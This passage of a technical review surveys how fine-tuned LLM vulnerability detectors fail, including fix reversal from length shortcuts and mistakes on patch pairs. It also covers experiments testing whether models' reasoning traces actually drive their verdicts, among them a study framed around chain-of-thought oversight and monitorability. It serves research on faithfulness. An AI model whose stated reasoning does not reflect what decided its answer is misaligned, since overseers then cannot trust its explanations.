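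Mistakes about weakness definitions were the most common type overall. In one test of DeepSeek-Coder, they made up 37% of the failures behind missed vulnerabilities. The category includes explanations that describe a real problem but misclassify it. This counts somewhat against the suggestion that a model defaults to "safe" when it can't build an argument for a flaw, because some of these models may have found the flaw and dismissed it. However, Huang and colleagues stress that a single language-model judge assigned the categories by reading text, and that the categories don't measure what happened inside the detector.

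### Different training data, same inability

In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) tested whether a different training set would help. Their benchmark, CWE-Trace, contains 417 Linux kernel patch pairs, which two reviewers checked by hand. Where a flaw involves several functions or a type definition, the sample includes them. Zibaeirad and Vieira fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-32B on each of five public datasets, producing 15 detectors. Each detector returns a verdict or abstains, and none writes an explanation. Abstentions count as errors.

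CodeLlama, which the researchers had not fine-tuned, scored highest at 52.1%, where guessing would get 50%. The best fine-tuned detector, Qwen3-4B trained on the LineVul dataset, scored 50.4%. Telling a model which weakness to look for, such as use-after-free, did not consistently improve results.

These averages hide very different habits. For vulnerabilities from before 2025, Llama-3.1-8B produced the following results without a hint:

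| Training data | Vulnerable functions called vulnerable | Patched functions called safe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 31.2% | 68.2% | 99.4 |
| MegaVul | 22.0% | 77.7% | 99.7 |
| PrimeVul | 1.0% | 97.8% | 98.8 |
| VDISC | 90.4% | 7.3% | 97.7 |

If a detector never abstains and its verdicts don't depend on the flaw, the two percentages add up to about 100. All four versions come close to that total, although one flags nearly everything and another nearly nothing. (Of the detectors trained on the other two datasets, Devign's abstained in 96% of cases and LineVul's caught 0.3% of vulnerabilities.) Zibaeirad and Vieira measure the lean toward one verdict with a Directional Failure Index, which is accuracy on vulnerable functions minus accuracy on patched ones. Averaged over questions with and without a hint, Llama's index was −41 before fine-tuning, −92 after training on PrimeVul and +86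 after training on VDISC.

They conclude that fine-tuning moves the output threshold and leaves the decision policy unchanged. The evidence that the threshold moves is strong. But if the policy were unchanged, the model would still rank functions in the same order of suspicion, and checking that requires the models' probabilities. The study compares only verdicts, so a fine-tuned model may have learned new reasons for flagging code that are just as useless as the old ones. Their related claim that a base model's initial lean outweighs fine-tuning fits Llama poorly, because Llama's lean depended heavily on the training data.

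The models were trained mostly on isolated functions with noisy labels but tested on longer samples with supporting code, so the unfamiliar format may also explain some of the failure.

### When the fix raises the alarm

Some detectors give a function a higher probability of being vulnerable after its flaw has been fixed, an error called *fix reversal*. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied CodeT5 and the three small fine-tuned models that Rahman and colleagues tested, CodeBERT, UniXcoder and GraphCodeBERT. None of the four writes an explanation. On 564 test pairs from PrimeVul, the models gave the vulnerable version the higher probability only 42% to 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the fix had lengthened the function by more than 15%, CodeBERT did so only 26% of the time.

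One of Bian and colleagues' examples is a function in the SerenityOS operating system that reads ZIP files. The original doesn't check the lengths of two fields, so it can read past the end of a buffer, and the fix adds the checks. CodeBERT didn't flag the original but flagged the fixed version. When they instead left the flaw in place and inserted comments that contained no words but took up as many tokens as the fix, CodeBERT flagged that version too.

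CodeBERT was apparently responding to length, which predicts vulnerability well in this dataset. Among the training functions, 0.27% of the shortest fifth are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth. Ranking the test functions by length alone puts a random vulnerable function above a random safe one 81% of the time, and CodeBERT's ranking does so 84% of the time. But 81% of the fixes in the training data make the function longer, so a model that relies on length would usually rate the fixed version as more likely to be vulnerable than the original.

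The researchers separate the two influences by adding and subtracting a hypothetical case, the vulnerable code at the length of the fixed code:

s(c⁺, L⁺) − s(c⁻, L⁻) = [s(c⁺, L⁻) − s(c⁻, L⁻)] + [s(c⁺, L⁺) − s(c⁺, L⁻)].

Here, s is the predicted probability, c is the code's content, L is its length, and the plus and minus signs mark the vulnerable and fixed versions. The first bracket is the effect of the fix at equal length, and the second is the effect of length alone. To estimate the first, the researchers padded the vulnerable version with ordinary comments until the two versions were equally long. On 133 suitable pairs, CodeBERT's share of correct rankings rose from 12% to 83%, but UniXcoder's rose only from 28% to 49%. When the padding comments were made only of hyphens, CodeBERT reached just 28%.

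This complicates the edit test for explanations. Suppose a detector's explanation of `store_name` is that nothing checks `len`, and the verdict stays "vulnerable" after a developer adds the check. The missing check may still have influenced the verdict, because the repair can lower the probability while the extra line raises it again. A control edit that adds the same amount of code without fixing the flaw would reveal this, especially if the experimenter compares probabilities as well as verdicts. No one has shown that extra code also raises the probability in larger models that write explanations, so for those models the control is a precaution.

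### Training on the order of the two versions

Bian and colleagues' remedy, CFVul, changes three things. CodeBERT normally reads only the first 510 tokens of a function, so it can miss a fix near the end entirely. CFVul reads the whole function in overlapping windows. During training, it gives the model the same length figure L̄ for both versions and adds a penalty:

log(1 + exp(−[f(z⁺, L̄) − f(z⁻, L̄)])).

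Here f is the raw score before conversion to a probability, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the model's internal representations of the two versions. The penalty is large when the fixed version scores higher and shrinks towards zero as the vulnerable version's score rises further above the fixed version's. At test time, the model receives one function and no patch. CFVul replaces the function's length with 32 reference lengths and averages the resulting probabilities.

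| Version of CodeBERT | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.9% |
| CFVul | 59.4% |
| CFVul without the windows | 48.9% |
| CFVul without the penalty | 39.0% |
| CFVul using each function's own length at test time | 39.4% |

For fixes that lengthen the function by more than 15%, the share of correct rankings rose from 26% to 48%. The other three models improved to between 51% and 58%. But CodeBERT's F1 fell from 22.5% to 19.3%, because length no longer helped as much with unrelated functions. A heavier penalty raised the share of correct rankings to 64% but made the model worse at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones of similar length.

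Even with CFVul, padding a vulnerable function with ordinary comments raised its predicted probability of being vulnerable about three-quarters of the time. The method removes the explicit length figure, but the model can still infer length from the code itself. The main results come from a single training run.

Bian and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test changes that look like fixes but leave the flaw in place, such as the 4,096-byte check on `len`. A model that ranks the pairs correctly may therefore be responding to the presence of a check and not to whether it is adequate.

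### Flawed code that never runs

A developer can also stop a flaw from causing harm without repairing it. In `store_name`, the `memcpy` call could go inside a branch that never runs, which would prevent the overflow but also stop the function from copying the name. In *SV-TrustEval-C*, Li, Branco and colleagues (2025) built test questions around such changes. They started from 377 C programs in the Juliet Test Suite, each with a safe and an unsafe function, and used a generator to place the code inside various branches. In each counterfactual question, the model must decide whether the altered code is safe and still works, avoids the flaw but no longer does its job, or triggers the flaw. It can also answer that it doesn't know.

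The researchers prompted the eleven general and coding models without fine-tuning them for vulnerability detection. The models chose an answer without explaining it. Most scored between 32% and 37%, about the same as guessing among the three substantive answers. The best, Llama-3.1-405B, scored 45%, or 63% when the prompt included worked examples. Many models favoured "triggers the flaw" even when the flawed code could never run.

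Li and colleagues interpret this as pattern matching, though some models may have had trouble with the multiple-choice format. The dead branch would still be a useful addition to the edit test for fine-tuned detectors. If the explanation is that `memcpy` overflows `buf`, but the verdict stays "vulnerable" when the call can't run, the detector may be responding to the call's presence. The explanation would then identify the right line but misstate why it affected the verdict.

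### What patch pairs imply for an explanation

When an explanation names the flaw that the patch removes, the patch serves as a cited-flaw edit. Llama trained on unrelated code with reasoning flagged 69.4% of vulnerable functions and 64.6% of patched ones. If every function belongs to a complete pair, the model flagged both versions in at least 69.4 + 64.6 − 100 = 34% of pairs. A developer who correctly repaired a vulnerable function that this model had flagged would therefore get "vulnerable" again at least about half the time.

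An explanation that named the flaw in those cases was at best an incomplete account of the verdict, unless the model overlooked the fix. Models could have overlooked the fix in many cases. Lu and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, for example, often reported flaws that developers had already fixed. Patch pairs alone can't show whether a model overlooked the fix or reached a verdict that never depended on the flaw.

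A change to "safe" only modestly supports the explanation. If Llama's verdicts on the two versions had been independent, it would still have changed from "vulnerable" to "safe" on about 25% of pairs, and from "safe" to "vulnerable" on about 20%. The difference between those figures is the 4.8-point gap.

If an explanation is faithful and names something the patch didn't change, such as `strcpy` in the earlier example, the model should call the patched code vulnerable too. Some of the 64.6% may be cases like this, where the model is wrong about the code but its repeated verdict is not evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

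These pairs could also serve as a control group, since the patch changed the function but not the code that the explanation blamed. Researchers could compare two flip rates among functions that the detector first called vulnerable:

flip rate when the patch removes the cited flaw − flip rate when the patch leaves it in place.

If the explanations reflect what decided the verdicts, the first rate should be clearly higher. This comparison would be less clean than one with purpose-built control edits, because explanations that identify the real flaw probably come from easier functions, where the fix is also easier to notice. But Huang and colleagues' experiments already produce the necessary data: an explanation for each function, a verdict on both versions, and the patch.

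## Does the verdict depend on the reasoning text?

To test whether a model uses its reasoning trace, researchers keep the input fixed, change the trace, and check whether the answer changes too. They have done this with many general models, but no published study seems to have done it with a model fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities.

### Five ways to change a trace

Suppose a detector reads `store_name`, writes this trace and then returns "vulnerable":

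1. `tag` has room for eight bytes, and `strcpy` copies five.
2. `buf` has room for 64 bytes.
3. Nothing limits `len`, so `memcpy` can write past the end of `buf`.

| Change | New trace | If the verdict stays "vulnerable" | If it becomes "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | steps 1 and 2, then a forced verdict | the detector didn't need step 3 | step 3 mattered, or the detector defaults to "safe" when interrupted |
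| Insert an error | step 3 becomes "the function returns early if `len` exceeds 64", and the detector continues | the detector ignored the error or corrected it | the verdict followed the text |
| Paraphrase it | the same three points in other words | the wording didn't matter | something in the wording did |
| Replace it with filler | a row of dots | the detector didn't need the content | the content mattered, or the dots confused the detector |
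| Swap in the opposite argument | a full argument that every copy fits | the detector ignored the argument or overruled it | the verdict followed the text |

The original trace leaves out the verdict because the detector might just copy a conclusion such as "so the function is vulnerable". A swapped trace that ended with "safe" would then flip the verdict without showing that the reasoning mattered.

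Another weakness of the inserted error is that the code contradicts it. A detector will return "vulnerable" whether it checks its notes against the code or ignores them. "Every caller limits `len` to 64" would be a fairer test, because nothing in the function contradicts it. As with edits to the code, the experiment also needs a control, such as "`tag` has room for 16 bytes", which is also false but has no bearing on the overflow. If this sentence flips the verdict just as often, the detector is reacting to the insertion itself rather than to the argument.

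### Where the tests come from

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed the first four tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a general assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions about subjects such as science, algebra and logic.

Researchers cut a model's reasoning off after a given sentence and asked for the answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

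A second model inserted a mistake by rewriting one sentence of the reasoning, and the first model continued from there. One problem asks what share of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. When the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the first model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

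The model was no more accurate with dots in place of its reasoning than with no reasoning, and paraphrasing the reasoning made almost no difference. The reasoning therefore seems to have helped this model through its content, not through extra computing time or information hidden in the wording.

Lanham and colleagues were cautious about what this proves because they had no independent way to find out how the model reached its answers. They also point out that reasoning written after a decision can still be a faithful explanation of it.

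### Needing the text and using it

A model that can answer a question without writing out its reasoning will often give the same answer when it does, whether or not it uses that text. On the easiest science questions, Lanham and colleagues' model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning. The two sets of answers therefore had to match on at least 92% of questions (96 + 96 − 100), so removing the reasoning could have changed at most 8% of answers, even if the text had determined every answer given with reasoning.

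*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) examined this comparison in three families of open general models. Some of the weaker models gave matching answers largely because they favoured a particular letter. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the match rate by how often a model chose the same letter after they shuffled the options. The corrected score tracked accuracy closely (R² = 0.74), so the researchers doubt that it measures faithfulness.

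Favouring one answer is an even bigger problem when there are only two possible verdicts, because a detector that nearly always returned "vulnerable" would nearly always give matching verdicts.

Measuring probabilities picks up effects that flip rates miss. *LIFT* (2025) scores step i of a trace by the drop in the answer's log-probability when that step and everything after it disappear:

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁ … rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁).

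Here q is the question, a is the answer and r₁ to rₙ are the steps. If removing step 3 lowered the probability of "vulnerable" from 99% to 60%, the score would be log(0.99 / 0.60), or about 0.5. A flip rate would miss this effect because the verdict would stay the same.

### After a planted error

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in the reasoning of three general models. They chose questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step, deleted the rest and made the model continue. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer:

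| Model | School maths | Exam questions | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4% | 22% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% | 63% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5% | 3% | 17% |

Jia and Mu conclude that the reasoning text matters more when a task is harder for the model. The pattern is clear for Gemma, whose accuracy without planted errors was 87% on the maths, 75% on the exam questions and 58% on the hard reasoning. The DeepSeek model, a smaller one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, fits the pattern less well, partly because the researchers kept only its longer traces.

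The figure for Gemma on hard reasoning is probably too high. In a random sample, human annotators found that the model had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. But they still found a higher rate on hard reasoning than on the exam questions (15%) or the maths (0%).

When a model reaches the right answer despite a planted error, it may have corrected the error openly ("wait, the problem says 3") or silently carried on as if the error weren't there. Jia and Mu tried to separate these cases with a language-model judge, which classed anywhere from 4% to 89% of them as silent, depending on its instructions. Two human annotators agreed with each other far more closely, and the judge's labels came closest to theirs under the strictest definition of a correction. A study of silent repairs in a vulnerability detector would also need to check its labels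 against human ones.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that models trained to reason at length usually recover. They tested nine such models, including versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with up to 14 billion parameters, but none fine-tuned for vulnerability detection. Each had already solved every problem in the test. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at five points with false facts, faulty steps, random characters or unrelated text, and sampled eight continuations each time. They counted a recovery when at least five were correct. Larger models recovered more often, and early interruptions did more damage.

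However, a model that recovers may still have relied on its reasoning. Irrelevant or misleading insertions could make the reasoning more than 200% longer, and the models may have needed that extra text to recover. To test this with `store_name`, an experimenter could insert the false length check and force a verdict immediately, then compare it with the verdict the detector gives after it continues writing. If the first is "safe" and the second is "vulnerable", the new text probably corrected the verdict.

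Paraphrasing the reasoning lowered accuracy in von Recum and colleagues' experiments, even though it ought to be harmless. The paraphrased reasoning contained fewer expressions of doubt such as "let me check", which seem to prompt these models to look for errors. So if a paraphrase flips a detector's verdict, it may just have removed a reminder to check, and the flip doesn't prove that the original wording contained hidden information.

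### Consistency and influence together

*RFEval* uses the fifth test, a planted argument for a different answer. OpenAI's o3 wrote one flawed argument for each of 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, law and code generation. The researchers inserted each argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They kept only cases where the argument opposed the model's original position, because an argument that agreed with it could hardly show any influence.

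The score combines two conditions:

RF = χ(o) × χ(o′) × κ(o, o′).

Here o is the original output and o′ is the output after the insertion. *Stance consistency*, χ, is 1 if the reasoning and answer support the same position throughout, or if the model identifies what was wrong before changing position. *Causal influence*, κ, is 1 if the insertion changes the position of the model's later reasoning or its answer. Each is otherwise 0, and failing any condition makes the score 0.

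Applied to `store_name`, with a planted argument that the function checks `len`, the rule gives these results:

| What the detector writes next | Verdict | Consistent? | Influenced? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts that `len` is safe | safe | yes | yes | 1 |
| accepts that `len` is safe | vulnerable | no | yes | 0 |
| argues that nothing limits `len`, without mentioning the planted claim | vulnerable | no | no | 0 |
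| points out that the planted check doesn't exist | vulnerable | yes | no | 0 |

The last row seems too harsh. The detector found the false claim, explained the mistake and gave a verdict that fits its explanation. A security team would want this behaviour, but the formula counts the unchanged verdict as a lack of influence.

Across twelve open reasoning models, none fine-tuned for vulnerability detection, 49.7% of cases failed. Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion, so this figure doesn't measure how often the text had no effect. Scores ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. Of the seven areas, code generation had the lowest average score, at 24%, and legal questions the highest, at 70%. The researchers suggest that models often fix mathematical or programming errors without comment because they can't continue the work otherwise. Vulnerability detection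 may share this problem, though a detector only has to judge code, not write it.

*RFEval* also compares versions of two model families that differ in their later training. The brackets show the share of problems where the planted argument opposed the model's original position:

| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% (69%) | 65.9% (42%) |
| SFT | 60.1% (74%) | 61.4% (70%) |
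| Reinforcement learning | 58.7% (54%) | not tested |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% (72%) | 50.9% (73%) |

SFT made little difference to MiMo's score. Olmo's score fell by 4.5 points, but its two versions qualified for very different shares of the problems, so the comparison is rough. Adding reinforcement learning after SFT lowered the score by 14 points in one family and 10 in the other, and the versions compared qualified for similar shares of the problems. The researchers' explanation is that SFT trains a model to reproduce a coherent trace and answer together, while the usual rewards in reinforcement learning depend on the format and the final answer. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from two families of general models and doesn't show what SFT on vulnerability explanations would do.

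### Removing a direction inside the model

One experiment does test vulnerability verdicts, though it changes the model's activations instead of its text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, prompted DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to analyse 200 pieces of code. Its developers distilled the model for general reasoning, not for vulnerability detection.

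They then fed the model its own earlier text and recorded its activations. They used these to train simple classifiers, called probes, to detect whether the text identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data or assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. Given a random text that took one of these steps and a random text that didn't, the probes scored the first higher 84% to 98% of the time.

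A classifier that saw only the words did about as well as the probes trained on the model's activations. The model was reading those words, so its activations would reflect them even if the words had played no part in the verdict. In 170 of the 200 cases, the probes didn't cover the reasoning trace, because the researchers' processing had kept only the text after it.

The second part of the experiment is more informative. Li and colleagues took the direction in the activations that best indicated "identifies a vulnerability" and removed the variation along it:

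h′ = h + (m − h·w)w.

Here h is the original activation, w is the unit-length direction, and m is the average value along w in other examples. They made this change while the model read the code and while it wrote its response. The change altered the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. It also removed the statement identifying a vulnerability from 13 of the 27 responses that originally contained one.

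Two runs without any change produced identical text, so chance variation between runs can't explain the results. The results suggest that something connected with identifying a vulnerability also affects the verdict. But the comparison with random directions is borderline (p = 0.051). With only five random directions, a direction of no special importance would rank first one time in six. The researchers could read both verdicts in only 36 of the 59 cases, so the true number of changes may be higher than 15.

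Even a much larger effect would leave the role of the text unclear because, as in Cox and colleagues' experiment, the change could affect the verdict directly as well as through the text. Li and colleagues therefore call the result evidence relevant to faithfulness, but say it doesn't establish selective control of the reasoning step. A follow-up could paste the altered reasoning text into the unaltered model and ask for a verdict. If that verdict also changed, at least part of the effect must have come through the text.

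### Testing the tests

Zaman and Srivastava tested several of these methods on general models whose beliefs they had edited, so they knew the reasons behind the models' answers. In one pair, for example, one model treats Berlin as the capital of France and the other treats London as the capital. Each model had two explanations, one that fitted its own edited belief and one that fitted the other model's. A good method should give the first a higher score, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

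| Test | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | 75% | 42% | 47% | 29% |
| Filler | 82% | 28% | 43% | 27% |
| Inserted mistakes | 49% | 41% | 58% | 42% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 56% | 61% | 58% |

The filler test worked well on factual questions for Qwen but did worse than chance for Gemma. The paraphrasing test was the most consistent, but it never beat chance by much. On questions that needed several facts, no test was significantly better than chance.

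Zaman and Srivastava suspect that unusual input explains some of the disagreement. An explanation cut off in the middle may lower the probability of an answer just because the model rarely sees such text. *LIFT* is more favorable to truncation because it avoids the unnatural or inconsistent steps that other edits introduce. Both points are reasonable, since truncation adds nothing false but forces the model to answer before the explanation is complete.

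The scores in the table use changes in probability. When Zaman and Srivastava counted only changed answers, the score for cutting the reasoning short fell from 75% to 3% for Qwen on factual questions. Their scoring treats a tie as a failure, so the drop probably came from ties between the two explanations rather than from the wrong one scoring higher. This is a good reason to record probabilities as well as changed verdicts when a detector has only two verdicts.

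The answer key may also be unreliable. The edits to the models' beliefs seem to have worked well for the factual questions but poorly for a set of analogies, and the researchers supplied the explanations themselves. The tests measure whether an answer depends on the text, while the key records whether the text matches the model's belief. If a model's answer depended heavily on an explanation that didn't match its belief, even a perfect test of causal faithfulness would look wrong when compared with the key.

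### What this leaves open for fine-tuned detectors

*VulnLLM-R* (2025) comes closest to such an experiment on a fine-tuned detector. It describes a seven-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. To save time, its developers stop the reasoning after a set length and force a final answer, which they found can even improve performance.

The verdict could still depend on the trace despite this result. Changes in individual verdicts can cancel out in the overall score, and the deleted part may have been repeated checking after the earlier text had already determined the verdict. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) applies the truncation, paraphrase and filler tests to fine-tuned models, but on other tasks.

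Results from general models don't support a confident prediction about fine-tuned detectors. These detectors struggle to tell vulnerable functions from patched ones, and Jia and Mu's results suggest that models rely more on their reasoning text when a task is hard. But their DeepSeek model seldom followed planted errors, and detectors trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, such as the one in *VulnLLM-R*, may also learn to check their reasoning.

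An experimenter could avoid most of the trouble with unusual input by having the detector write 20 traces for `store_name`, with some randomness in the sampling. The experimenter would delete any statement of the verdict from each trace, then record the probability the detector assigns to "vulnerable" after reading it. Since the code and the model are the same every time, any difference in that probability must come from the text. If the probability stayed at 95% both after traces that reported a problem with `memcpy` and after traces that reported no problem, the text would have little influence on this verdict. If all 20 traces reported a problem with `memcpy`, the experimenter would have no contrasting traces to compare and would have to go back to planting arguments.

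## Do fine-tuned models copy a teacher's reasoning without using it?

A student model can learn to copy its teacher's reasoning and give the right verdict without learning to use the reasoning to reach the verdict. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't penalise this. In experiments outside security, training on rationales has improved student models even when researchers scrambled the rationales or put them after the answer. Whether the same happens in vulnerability detectors is still an open question, because the only relevant comparison changed both the detector's training and its test-time behaviour.

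### One verdict among hundreds of tokens

Let x be a function's code, e₁ to eₙ the tokens of the teacher's explanation, and v the correct verdict. SFT adjusts the student to minimise

L = −Σ log p(eᵢ | x, e₁ … eᵢ₋₁) − log p(v | x, e₁ … eₙ).

Each term measures how badly the student predicted the next token, given the code and the teacher's text so far. (Real detectors write the verdict in several tokens, such as "The code is vulnerable", but only one of them has to differ between the two verdicts.)

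In *VulnLLM-R*, the detector's answers average 362 tokens, so a one-token verdict would make up less than 0.3% of an answer. Its share of the loss can also be small. If 300 explanation tokens contribute an average of 0.5 each, they add 150 to the loss. A verdict guessed with 50% probability adds −log 0.5, or about 0.69, while a confident and correct one adds almost nothing. Going from guessing to confident, correct verdicts would therefore lower the total loss by less than 0.5%. Early in training, the student can reduce the loss far more by learning the teacher's vocabulary.

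The formula also has no term for where the verdict comes from. Like the two detectors described earlier, two students could write the same trace while one takes its verdict from the trace and the other from the code. If both gave the correct verdict a probability of 99% on the training functions, their losses would be equal. SFT never pairs one function with explanations that argue for different verdicts, so it can't penalise the student that takes its verdict from the code.

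The loss allows students to base their verdicts on the code alone, but they don't necessarily learn to do so. Concluding "vulnerable" after writing "`memcpy` can write past the end of `buf`" is much easier than judging C code directly. A student that ignored its explanation would need to memorise the training functions or recognise flaws without writing anything down. Most students probably base their verdicts on their own text. The bigger worry is how the text came to support that verdict.

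### Guessing first and arguing afterwards

A teacher given the label can reveal it in the first sentence of its explanation. For `store_name`, it might open with "This function copies data without checking its length", and for the repaired version, with "This function checks the length before copying". The student is given only the code and must write one of these openings before any analysis.

With unlimited data and a large enough student, SFT would make the student reproduce the distribution of the teacher's explanations given the code:

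p(e | x) = Σ P(y | x) × T(e | x, y), summed over both labels y.

P(y | x) is the probability of label y given code x, and T(e | x, y) is the probability that a teacher who knows the label writes explanation e. A perfect imitator would produce y and e together with probability P(y | x) T(e | x, y). Drawing a label at random from P(y | x) and then writing the teacher's argument for it gives the same distribution, so the imitator's output would look exactly like a guess followed by a matching argument.

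Some invented numbers show what happens next. Suppose the student can tell from the code only that a function has a 60% chance of being vulnerable. The teacher uses the "without checking" opening for half of such functions when they are vulnerable and for 1% when they are safe. Once that sentence is in the text, Bayes' rule gives a probability of "vulnerable" of

0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.01) ≈ 99%.

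In the training data this jump is justified, because the teacher had the answer when it chose the sentence. At test time the student chooses the sentence itself based on a 60% guess, and 40% of the functions that look like this one are safe. The student still continues as if the answer were certain, writing several more sentences about `memcpy` before it returns "vulnerable".

Such an explanation agrees with its verdict, and swapping in the opposite argument might well flip the verdict, as in the previous section's tests. But the explanation's opening determines the verdict, and the analysis after it has no effect.

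Guessing is less of a concern when the flaw is obvious, because the student can recognise it while reading the code and its first sentence is a real finding. The risk is greatest for functions that take several steps to judge, including most patch pairs that differ by one condition. If the rationale opened with "`buf` has room for 64 bytes", the student could at least work out the rest before giving a verdict.

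### What the teachers knew

Huang and colleagues' TrapEval framework gives its teacher the label, the CWE entry and the commit message, and instructs it to combine all the known facts into a step-by-step account of whether and why the code is vulnerable. The teacher, which they name as GPT-5.4, could therefore reveal the label early in its account. The student later receives only the code and a request to think step by step. The published procedure includes no check for rationales that give the label away.

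The commit message may do as much harm as the label. If it reads "fix overflow for long names", the teacher can go straight to the `memcpy` call without considering `strcpy`. A student trained on the teacher's explanation learns to name a line confidently, but the explanation doesn't show how to choose that line. The student may also learn to state facts that its input doesn't contain, such as whether an attacker controls `len`. That could help explain why the student models in Huang and colleagues' study invented code and misjudged which inputs to trust, although nobody has tested the connection.

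DAGVul, the method that makes a model write its reasoning as linked steps, gives its teacher a reference explanation of the flaw and filters out reasoning traces that leak it. According to *Beyond True or False*, the filter rejects a trace if it uses the reference's explicit terms or if an embedding model scores the two texts' similarity above 0.8. The researchers allow three new attempts and then drop the example. Security experts chose the 0.8 threshold by hand on a pilot sample.

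This filter catches a teacher that copies the answer's wording, but a trace can reveal the verdict in other words. For example, "This function trusts its caller too much" might share no technical terms with the reference and still leave little doubt about the label. The filter also can't be very strict, because a correct explanation of a flaw should resemble the reference explanation.

A more direct check would be to show a judge only the first sentence of each training rationale, without the code, and have it guess the label. If it guessed correctly 95% of the time, the student would have to commit to a verdict in its first sentence. Repeating the test with two sentences, then three, would show where the label usually becomes apparent.

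Another approach is to withhold the label from the teacher, so that the label can't influence how the teacher's trace opens. VulnLLM-R had DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B each analyse every training function eight times, and kept the shortest trace that reached the right answer. Where every attempt failed, the models tried again with handwritten advice about the weakness type, which yielded about 30% more examples.

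Traces that reach the right answer by luck can still get through. The teacher must name the right CWE for a vulnerable function, whereas for a safe function it only has to answer "no". Eight random yes-or-no guesses would include at least one "no" 99.6% of the time. Keeping the shortest trace may then favour the one with the least checking. Some of the advice to the teacher also suggests a shortcut. For CWE-121, a kind of buffer overflow, the advice is to recognise an added condition on data size as a fix. The useless 4,096-byte check on `len` would fit that description.

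Hindsight also enters later, when DeepSeek-R1 condenses the successful traces to their important steps. The student trains on these summaries after training on the full traces. Because DeepSeek-R1 already has the conclusion when it summarises, it can easily drop a false start that the teacher's later correction made irrelevant. But false starts are part of how the teacher reached its verdict, and they would show a student how to revise its reasoning.

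### Training on reasoning that makes no sense

Student models can benefit from a teacher's rationales even when the rationales don't form a coherent argument. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) reports that small students answering commonsense questions did better when the rationale came after the answer in the training text than when it came before. A student trained with the answer first can stop as soon as it has answered, so the rationale plays no part in producing the answer. Shuffling the rationale's tokens preserved the benefit, and so did keeping only a few important ones. The rationales apparently showed which ideas connect a question to its answer, and the students learned those connections during training.

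In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly and colleagues trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, as reasoning traces. In one version, they paired each maze with an unrelated trace. These models did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and in some cases did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid steps followed by a valid path.

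In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), Bhambri and colleagues found a similar disconnect in question answering. They split each question into a classification step and a retrieval step to check the student's intermediate work. Correct steps did not reliably lead to correct answers, and the two were only weakly correlated.

But scrambling sometimes lowers accuracy. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations Structure, Not Content, Is What Matters!* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 17,000 long traces, mostly to solve hard mathematics and coding problems. Training on traces that ended in wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, while shuffling or deleting steps lowered it far more.

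The difference may come from the tasks. A commonsense question takes little reasoning, so a student can benefit from relevant words in any order. A competition problem takes many dependent steps, and a student that never learned to order them can't solve it. Vulnerability detection has features of both. A yes-or-no answer is easy to guess from general impressions, but a reliable one often requires following a value through the code.

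The most closely related evidence from security suggests that the content of the traces matters too. *VulnLLM-R* also trained a version of its detector on the teachers' raw traces, including those with wrong verdicts, and it did much worse than the finished detector. The paper contrasts this with s1, an earlier project on mathematics and coding, where traces with wrong answers remained useful. It attributes the difference to a small model already knowing plenty of mathematics before fine-tuning but having to learn security facts from the traces.

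That is plausible, but a trace with a wrong verdict also trains the student to give a wrong verdict, so the bad labels alone could have caused the damage. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, a trainer would keep each correct verdict and replace its explanation with one written for a different function that has the same verdict. No detector study in this literature seems to have done this.

The developers also describe two failed attempts, without giving figures for either. Cutting the teachers' traces short made the student considerably worse, which they attribute to the broken logic. Yet, as mentioned earlier, cutting off the finished student's own traces at test time could improve its results. A student may therefore need to learn from complete traces without needing to write them itself. The developers also tried adding general reasoning examples from Sky-T1-17k, a collection covering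 mathematics, science and coding. This didn't help, so the student evidently didn't lack a general habit of thinking step by step.

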